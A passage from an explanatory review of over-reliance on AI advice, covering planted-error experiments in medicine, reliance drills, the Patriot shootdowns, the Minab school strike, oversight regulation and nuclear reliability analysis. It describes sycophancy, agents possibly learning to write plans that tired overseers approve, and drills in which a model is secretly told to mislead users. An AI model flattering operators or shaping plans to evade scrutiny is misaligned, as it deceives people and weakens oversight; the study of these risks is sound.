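More reliance did not produce more of the errors the researchers were looking for. They counted cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one type of DNA test, and the final estimate was on the wrong side with the AI's. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, with 19 cases under time pressure and 19 without. The 7% is a share of all estimates, not just those made with wrong advice, so it is not comparable with the over-reliance rates given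 earlier. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of values, that difference could be due to chance.

The AI's advice also moved experts from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one, but only 29 times. It therefore did slightly more harm than good when experts judged whether a sample was suitable for the test, even though it made their estimates more accurate on average.

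Earlier studies disagree about time pressure too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and one from 2022 in which they relied on it less. One reason may be that time pressure affects both whether people consult an adviser and how far they believe it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants in the simulated formaldehyde plant preferred the written procedures on the screen to the AI adviser. Some turned to the AI mainly when they realised they had no time to follow the procedures properly.

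Participants who tried to follow both the AI and the procedures sometimes thought the two contradicted each other, and then stopped using the AI. The researchers had not planted any errors, so these observations are better evidence of when people use an adviser than of when it misleads them. Still, an operator who consults the AI only when there is no time for the procedure also has the least time to check the AI's answer.

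A ten-second countdown also does a poor job of reproducing the time pressure of a busy shift. The pressure in a pathology laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and a pathologist can still spend longer on a difficult one.

### Experience and training

Two experiments on breast imaging give very different impressions of how well experience protects people from wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 fictional cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was wrong in half of the evaluations. The table shows how often these residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, and how often the radiologists in the 2023 experiment chose the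 right BI-RADS rating.

| Participants | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents in years 1 to 3 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
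| Residents in years 4 and 5 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In both experiments, the more experienced participants resisted wrong advice better. But years of practice cannot explain why the very experienced radiologists lost almost 37 points while the senior residents, who were still in training, were hardly affected.

Differences between the tasks can probably explain why the residents and the radiologists responded differently. The residents read a description of what the scan showed, which included the evidence against a wrong estimate, while the radiologists had to find that evidence in an image. The wrong risk estimates were also far from the right ones, by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the senior residents noticed. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct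 suggestions in a row. Expertise may protect well against errors that are easy to recognise but poorly against errors that take effort to find.

The junior residents made their worst errors on malignant cases, where errors are most dangerous. When the AI gave a false estimate for a malignant case, the share of correct recommendations fell from 92% to 48%. The residents trusted the AI enough to leave a probable cancer without the right follow-up.

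In the pathology experiment, people with more experience also relied less on the AI. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step through four bands of experience, or 0.18 from the lowest to the highest. Only two of the 28 participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate for beginners is weak. But Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Experience usually seems to help, but probably not enough to justify leaving experts out of a test.

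Confidence is a worse guide to how much operators rely on AI. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. A supervisor who sees a confident operator cannot tell whether the confidence comes from the operator's own judgement or from the AI's advice.

General training in AI does not prevent over-reliance either. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians, so the course may have made the drop smaller.

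### Explanations and warnings

Developers often add explanations to help users catch an AI's mistakes. The markings on the data served this purpose in the Ohio State study, and in some cases they contradicted the AI's prediction. The markings made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen. Rayo told Ohio State University that the red bar "swept everything else away." Without the prediction, the markings influenced participants in the same way as the predictions did, but more weakly.

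This is hard to square with Skitka's explanation, because the contrary evidence was on the same screen and the AI had pointed it out.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, citing a 2023 study that found explanations can reduce over-reliance. The results may differ because some explanations are much easier to check than others. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the AI has circled, but checking a fluent argument for a rare disease takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this as one reason why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps but did not improve their reasoning about complex cases in the one randomised trial that the review includes, though that trial did not test the idea.

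Warnings about reliability have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

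The trial tested all these warnings together, so it does not show which of them helped. They may also help less in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors and there was no particular reason for the three checking models to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar material may make it too, and the traffic light would then be green. Two control-room readings can likewise agree because they come from the same faulty sensor.

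### The order in which advice appears

A common proposal is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Sánchez recommends this for doctors, but presents the benefit as a hypothesis. None of the experiments in this section randomly varied whether the advice came before or after a person's own judgement.

The indirect evidence is mixed on whether to delay the advice until people have made their own judgement. In the flight-planning studies of the 1990s, people who saw a proposed route explored fewer alternatives, which is a reason to delay the advice. But the pathologists all made their own estimates first and still gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. They had made those estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them, so a judgement made a minute before seeing the advice could offer more protection.

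The order of right and wrong advice may also affect the result of a test. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. After a language model failed to help the pilots in the first scenario, most of them ignored it in the second. In *To Err Is AI!*, people who saw an AI's weaknesses early also relied on it less. None of this shows how large the effect is. Researchers could measure it by giving half the participants the wrong answers early and the other half the same answers late.

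### The objection that planted errors are too common

Twelve wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms is an error rate of 30%, far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The other experiments had similar or higher rates.

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | Where the errors came from | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms | Planted | Other mammograms with right advice |
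| Physicians in Pakistan | 3 of 6 cases | Planted | Other physicians with right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of 300 evaluations | Planted | Same cases with right advice, seen by other residents |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 consultations | The AI's own | Physicians who could not see the advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors in about half of 20 images | The AI's own | Same experts without AI |

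Researchers use such high error rates to collect enough responses to wrong advice. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, each radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to see 12 errors.

A high error rate in an experiment would not be a problem if people were equally likely to follow a given wrong suggestion whether errors were common or rare. An analyst could then estimate how often people in hospitals act on wrong advice by multiplying the share of wrong advice that people followed in the experiment by the frequency of wrong advice in hospital records.

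People's behaviour probably depends on the error rate. A radiologist who notices a mistake in every third or fourth case may become suspicious, while one who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may stop checking. If so, the experiments underestimate how often people follow a rare error. But participants have less reason to be careful when no patient can be harmed, so the experiments may also overestimate it, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

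Experiments with planted errors cannot show whether an AI adviser does more good than harm. For evidence on that question, Sánchez cites a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise. This result is compatible with the mammography experiment, because radiologists who are easy to mislead can still find more cancers with an AI that rarely misleads them.

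Planted errors can also be unrealistic in content. A real AI adviser tends to fail on unusual or ambiguous cases, where people are also likely to struggle. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians who were not shown the wrong diagnoses still made many of them. A researcher who plants an error in an easy case can measure the advice's influence cleanly but learns little about the errors that people and the AI would share. Using the AI's own mistakes avoids this problem if the test includes enough of them.

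Planted errors can show that a particular situation misleads people and how its features change the result. If nurses follow a false prediction more often with one display than with another, the difference is informative even if both rates would be lower on a ward. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that developers who only patch each failure they find will miss others and may create new ones. They recommend also using the tests to help people notice and recover from unexpected failures.

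### Reliance drills

Planting rare errors in people's ordinary work would make these tests much less artificial. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill. An organisation secretly makes its AI system give a bad answer and sees whether the user rejects it. The drill is modelled on the phishing test, in which a company sends its staff fake scam emails to see who clicks.

Hunter and colleagues set out five steps:

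1. Decide what counts as a bad answer. Where any mistake matters, the drill can use a small one. Where speed also matters, the organisation has to decide how inaccurate a quick answer can be before it is worse than a slow one.
2. Assess the risk and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a training environment.
3. Run the drill, either by editing the AI's answer or by secretly instructing the model to mislead the user convincingly.
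4. Check for harm, including to staff morale.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training or changes in how the organisation makes decisions.

The main example is a doctor whose AI assistant drafts replies to patients' emails. In one draft out of 1,000, the assistant would deliberately include a small but important medical error. If the doctor tried to send that draft, the system would block the email and point out the mistake. Doctors could suspend these drills during an emergency.

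A planted error could reach a patient. If 1,000 doctors each sent 50 such emails a day, the system would plant 50 errors a day. If the doctors missed half of them, the system would have to block 25 emails a day. If the block failed once in 1,000 times, a patient would receive deliberately false medical information about every 40 days. A hospital would have to weigh that risk against the natural errors that the drills might prevent, and explain the policy to its patients.

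Drills also have less visible drawbacks. Staff may become anxious about constant testing, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. They may also switch to an outside AI tool that has no drills, which would leave the organisation knowing less than before. Hunter and colleagues suggest talking to users after each drill to prevent this.

A drill is also a weak test of any one person. At one error per 1,000 emails, a doctor who sends 50 a day would face about a dozen drills in a year. If the doctor missed six of 12, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. A failed drill does not prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following the AI on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A doctor who did not know about a drug interaction would have missed it without the AI too.

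The results would be more useful if an organisation combined them across staff and sorted them by situation. Fifty doctors doing 12 drills each would provide 600 data points, enough to show whether they miss more errors in, say, repeat prescriptions than in test results. Phishing tests usually focus on who clicked, but finding dangerous situations requires data on what kind of message they clicked on.

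The method is still a proposal. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial with at least 150 medical students who would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors near the start, and feedback on how they handled them. If the third group then followed fewer of the AI's unplanted errors than the second, the training would have worked. If the third group's overall score fell, the students might have become too suspicious.

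Some work is too dangerous for a drill of this kind. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command and control, where a deliberately false warning could cause a catastrophe. For military operators who assess threats with AI, they recommend long exercises in a dedicated training environment, so that people have time to tire and get used to the system before it makes a mistake.

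## Accidents in military targeting and what regulators now require, 2003 to 2026

Military operators have killed people by acting on wrong information from automated systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft that its computer had classified as enemy missiles. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Official inquiries explained the Patriot shootdowns in some detail, but most of what is known about the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials, who disagree about AI's role.

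### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

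The computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered the query. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet descending towards its base. The Tornado's failure to answer also carried more weight than it should have. The computer had already used this in classifying the jet as a missile, so it was not independent confirmation for the crew.

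The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers the query, had a fault. The likeliest cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger any warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the encrypted signal before the engines started and found it working. The aircraft could also identify itself with an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for that. (A power failure might have silenced both signals, so loading the codes would not necessarily have saved the crew.)

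The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore could not see the wider airspace picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. They had trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system," and to recognise general types of threat rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

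A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Patriot missile system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. At the same error rate, in a war with 900 incoming missiles and as many sorties, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. Crews could reasonably trust the system's alarms in the second war but not in the first, although it would be equally accurate in both.

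In early April, another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

Before the war, an analyst searching for such situations could have started with the encrypted identification signal, which was known to be unreliable. The Defense Science Board task force wrote that the signal's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The other conditions were harder to find. British engineers were best placed to discover that the transponder could fail without a warning. The US Army knew what its software classified as a missile and which batteries lacked equipment. Airspace planners had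 set the return route without allowing for the Patriot batteries' positions.

The combination was less obvious before the accident than it looks now. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors and rejected others after examining the evidence. A team that had listed 40 possible weaknesses in 2002 would have had 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three to consider, without evidence from an accident to help identify which ones mattered.

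The team would not have needed the exact combination, though. A simulator trial in which a friendly aircraft flies towards an isolated battery and does not answer would have covered a broken transponder, missing codes and a pilot who forgot a switch. A narrower trial about anti-radiation missiles would have been worse, because it could have led to a fix that would not have protected Lieutenant White.

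The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. These supporting changes matter most, because a crew with the final say but only a minute to decide and no other source of information would have had little reason to overrule the computer.

### What is known about the strike on Minab

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school strike by November 26, 2026. A senior officer from outside US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had reportedly submitted a report in April. In the dispute that followed, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings, a defence official said in July that the investigation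 was continuing, and President Trump told an interviewer that he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

Some facts are still fairly secure. Initial military reviews, completed within a week, indicated that the United States was responsible, although the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. Just Security lists other visible changes: the watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Central Command worked out the target's coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

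The death toll is less certain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile site. That might explain why the area was a target, but not why the targeting records did not show a school.

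The reports of ignored warnings come from unnamed sources, who told Cohen that databases flagged the information on potential targets as badly out of date and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency." The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

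Other evidence never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an analyst had noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder also cites a report that the satellite imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. The age of the imagery would then be only part of the explanation, because comparing it with older images could have revealed the change.

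### Whether AI was to blame

The main automated system was Maven, software built by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets and weapons. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's account of the unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The article's headline overstates this account, in which AI is one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

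*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account, based on former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether they did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. His article appeared in March, before the investigating officer submitted a report, so the later accounts may rest on better evidence.

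Reports also differ on what Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven, did. According to The Decoder, it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

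If Maven recommended the school building as a target and officers accepted the recommendation, they over-relied on an AI adviser. If Maven only displayed a label that a person had entered years earlier, the officers relied on a bad record and might have made the same mistake with a paper list. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures don't help decide between the two explanations, because the mistake in Minab was about the building's use rather than a failure to see it.

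AI may also have contributed by speeding up the strikes. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material on each target. But analysts could have checked a fixed compound on a decades-old list before the war. If comparing a target with a current image took an hour, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week.

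### What a search could have found in Minab

A search team would have had to consider a low-priority fixed site, a record that nobody had updated, a civilian building that had once belonged to a base, and commanders in a hurry. These conditions are easy to imagine. The Decoder notes that target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and that in 2020 Congress's auditors described long-standing faults in the database system. Analysts could have searched the target list for old entries for sites that had visibly changed, or automatically compared the list with public maps.

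Such a search still looks more effective in hindsight than it would have been. If most of the targets carried a warning about old information, the warning on this one would not have stood out. An automatic comparison would also flag irrelevant changes such as new car parks and repaired roofs. But if it flagged 200 sites out of 1,000, analysts would have had far fewer cases to check than the thousands of combinations facing a Patriot team.

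Commanders reportedly saw the warnings and went ahead, which was harder to predict. An exercise could have tested for this by putting a school with an outdated military label on a practice target list shortly before a deadline and seeing whether anyone removed it.

The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that leaders did not order the usual third stage of review, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. They also said that Central Command restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers who were still planning strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Patriot task force in 2003 and later advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a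 human or a machine decided.

### Duties to warn and duties to search

The European Union's AI Act would not have applied to either case, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. For civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first, Article 14 requires developers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A developer might argue that a paragraph in the manual and a training session are enough to meet the last requirement.

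Article 9 comes closer to requiring developers to search for situations that mislead operators. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before it goes on the market. Over-reliance is one of these risks even without misuse, since an operator who follows the system's recommendation is using it as intended. But the article prescribes no method for this search, and it does not specifically require tests in which operators receive wrong advice. A developer who measured only the software's accuracy could try to claim that this was enough.

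These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not "rely primarily" on it. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration said that people are more prone to automation bias when time is short. Under that guidance, a sepsis alarm like the one in Henderson is a regulated device. The agency revised the guidance in January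 2026 and is now more lenient towards some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

The exemption lets software avoid device regulation if clinicians are able to review its reasoning, without anyone testing whether they do. Busy doctors may not review it, just as the students in Skitka's study mostly obeyed false directives even though they could check their gauges at any time.

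For products that remain regulated, the agency's 2016 guidance on human factors describes a process much closer to a scenario search. Manufacturers look for ways users could make mistakes, identify the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm, and watch people do those tasks in realistic simulations. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. With 15 people, a mistake that one user in five makes will appear at least once in about 96% of tests, but a mistake that one in 20 makes will appear in only 54%. The test can also miss over-reliance if the software gives good advice in every simulated case. The guidance is not legally binding and does not single out wrong AI advice as something to test.

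American and European standards for large aircraft require manufacturers, as far as practicable, to give pilots the means to manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. A manufacturer can hardly do that without first identifying those errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person and systems that work with one as a team. In it, the agency asks developers for evidence on human factors. The agency proposed more detailed provisions in November 2025.

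Nuclear regulators have so far relied mainly on existing rules and general principles. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on AI that sets out what developers should consider, including how people will work with the system, but it creates no new requirements. When the NRC reviews a new control room, it expects trials in which crews handle simulated emergencies. Those trials could include a faulty AI adviser, but the search described in NUREG-1792 is still only a recommendation.

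Warnings take little effort to provide and are easy for an inspector to verify, which may be why providing them is the clearest duty in the AI Act. But they are weak protection, since neither Skitka's instructions to check nor the Pakistani physicians' AI course kept people from following wrong advice. An inspector who wanted evidence that a developer had searched for the situations in which people follow wrong advice would need to see which situations the developer considered, why it dropped some of them, and what people did in the rest.

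### Whether overseers can do what the rules assume

Oversight rules rely on a person being able to stay alert, understand what a system is doing and step in when necessary. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that working with AI agents weakens these abilities. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and may ask the user to approve some of them. The user has to follow the plan, judge each request and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. After enough routine requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

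The longer-term problem is lack of practice. Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation takes away the everyday work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them with the rare emergencies. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when they train a system, approvals from tired users may teach it to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve without much scrutiny.

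Decades of research on automation support the point about attention, but some of the evidence on lost skills comes from users' own reports and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, so it is hard to say how quickly or how much a working overseer's judgement declines.

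Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. People may also learn that the agent is usually right and stop reading its plans. To the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, they reply that users rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong.

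The objection that better AI will make oversight unnecessary is harder to dismiss, because fewer errors can get through with a better agent even if its overseer is much worse at the job. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors a year and an alert overseer catches 60, so 40 get through. If a better agent makes 20 and its bored overseer catches four, only 16 get through. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that errors will disappear, and that the remaining ones are likely to be the rare cases people are least prepared for. Their reply is a good reason not to rely on the overseer, but it does not show that the better agent is more dangerous overall.

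Mitchell and colleagues still support human review. Developers cannot list every way a flexible agent might fail before they release it, so somebody has to be able to stop it while it is running. A person may also know something that the system does not, as Adam Hart did when he saw his patient's catheter. And a legal requirement gives reviewers some standing to refuse when they are under pressure from a manager or a deadline to approve.

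Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to make the review more than a formality. Users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Organisations could assign reviews to people who don't benefit from approval, monitor whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and plant known errors, as in a reliance drill. Some of these measures work even when the reviewer is tired. However, monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, though they have not tested a combination.

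The strongest argument against requiring only human review is that it can replace other precautions. A developer who writes "a person approves every action" in a risk assessment may see no need to look for the cases in which that person will approve a mistake. Regulators could avoid this by not counting human review as a safeguard until the developer has shown that reviewers catch wrong advice in realistic conditions, with the time and information they would have in actual use. The Patriot crew's approval would have counted for very little, since they had one minute and no independent way to check the computer's output.

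## Applying the search to AI advisers, 2025 to 2026

The search methods from nuclear safety are older than today's AI advisers, and analysts are only beginning to adapt them. Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA*, a page in an online guide to AI in nuclear plants, makes the most direct proposal: AI advice can itself create an error-forcing context, because a confident recommendation can make a harmful action look correct. The wiki draws on six reports that Michael Hildebrandt, of the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, wrote in 2026.

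### AI advice as an error-forcing context

The operators at Three Mile Island drew the wrong conclusion themselves from a misleading valve light and water level. An AI adviser can give operators the wrong conclusion, along with reasons for it. Under the proposal, analysts would therefore add three questions to an ATHEANA search. What plant conditions could make the AI give wrong advice? How would that advice fit with what the operator already expects? What would lead the operator to follow it instead of noticing the mistake?

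Nuclear AI Wiki's *Scenario 9* suits these questions. An earthquake coincides with a coolant leak, and the readings look like those of a standard loss-of-coolant accident, although the underlying cause is different. This combination was absent from the AI models' training data, so they may identify it as the closest familiar accident. Operators who have practised that accident many times in a simulator would probably expect it too, and the alarms after an earthquake would leave them little time to investigate readings that don't fit. The wiki recommends that the adviser show the conflicting evidence and state its uncertainty. This recommendation is a goal for designers, and the scenario is a written exercise rather than a test with crews.

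Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends starting with ATHEANA to find the dangerous situations. Analysts would then use IDHEAS-ECA, one of the NRC's newer methods, to work out how a crew might fail in each situation, and SPAR-H to estimate the probabilities. SPAR-H multiplies a basic error rate by factors such as stress and available time. It is poorly suited to AI advice because an operator's earlier action can change what the AI recommends, which then changes what the operator does next. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5*, all the numbers in its examples are illustrative because no data from nuclear tests of AI advice existed as of April 2026.

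Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* lists three new kinds of failure to model: following wrong advice, overriding right advice, and accepting fabricated information as fact. The categories overlap. An operator who stops a pump because the AI invented a reading has both followed wrong advice and accepted a fabrication, so an analyst who added the probabilities would count that failure twice.

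### What language models add

A conventional alarm either sounds or doesn't, but a language model can also explain a wrong answer in detail, and the explanation may read just as well as one for a right answer. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* says specific wrong advice is more dangerous than vague wrong advice. "Stop the injection pumps, because the pressurizer is 90% full" gives a crew something to do, while "consider reviewing the injection flow" leaves the decision to them. Vague advice is also risky, according to the wiki's page on automation bias, because operators may stop reading the AI's output if most of it is generic, and then miss a real warning.

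Some evidence suggests that language models produce advice that looks ready to use but has little visible support. In 2026, Nias, Aryal and colleagues collected 240 answers to decision-support questions for *LLM Forensic Evaluation*. Some questions were maritime, such as whether an approaching object was a ship. People rated each answer on several five-point scales. Average scores were between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for offering a usable course of action, but 2.4 for showing sources and assumptions. The raters often disagreed, and they judged how an answer would come across, not whether it was correct. The study also did not test whether anyone would act on the answers.

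Language models may also agree with an operator who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If an operator types "I think we should stop injection, since the level is high," the model may find reasons to support the idea. Its answer then looks like a second opinion but largely repeats the operator's own. The research cited in the wiki dates from 2023 and 2024 and may not describe newer models, so analysts should measure sycophancy in the adviser they actually have.

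Nuclear AI Wiki gives conflicting advice about when operators should consult the AI. Its page on automation bias tells them to record their own assessment first, so that the AI doesn't sway them. *Sycophancy* tells them to consult the AI before stating a view, so that they don't sway its answer. Operators can do both if they write down their assessment first and the system does not pass it to the AI, and the sycophancy page suggests keeping the operator's position out of the query. The wording of a question can still reveal that position, though. "Is it safe to stop injection now?" suggests the answer the crew hopes for, so a standard request for a diagnosis would be safer.

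The last problem is stated confidence. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Calibration*, language models judge their own accuracy fairly well on routine questions and worse on hard ones. Suppose an adviser always reports 90% confidence, but is right 91% of the time in ordinary conditions and only 40% of the time in a rare condition that accounts for one case in 100. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 90%, which matches its stated confidence even though that confidence is far too high in the rare condition. *Calibration* suggests displaying the adviser's past accuracy on similar questions next to its confidence. That would help with common questions, but a rare condition may have no past cases.

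### A procedure built from the earlier methods

Each of the earlier methods covers part of the problem. CESA starts from harmful actions, ATHEANA looks for conditions that mislead a crew, and tests that give people wrong advice measure what they do. The following procedure combines these methods, but nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

1. List the harmful actions an operator could take. Procedures supply most of them, as in CESA. The four kinds of unsafe control action in STPA help to add actions that come too early or too late, or that the operator wrongly leaves out.
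2. For each action, find conditions in which the AI would wrongly recommend it. Analysts can propose conditions with ATHEANA's guide words, then connect the adviser to a simulator and vary the conditions by computer. They should run each condition many times, since a language model can answer the same question differently.
3. Add the human factors that would make the advice convincing, such as the crew's training, its informal rules, the time available and the place where contrary evidence appears.
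4. Check who could notice the mistake in time, and whether that person has any information that did not come from the adviser.
5. Put operators into the situation and compare what they do with and without the wrong advice.

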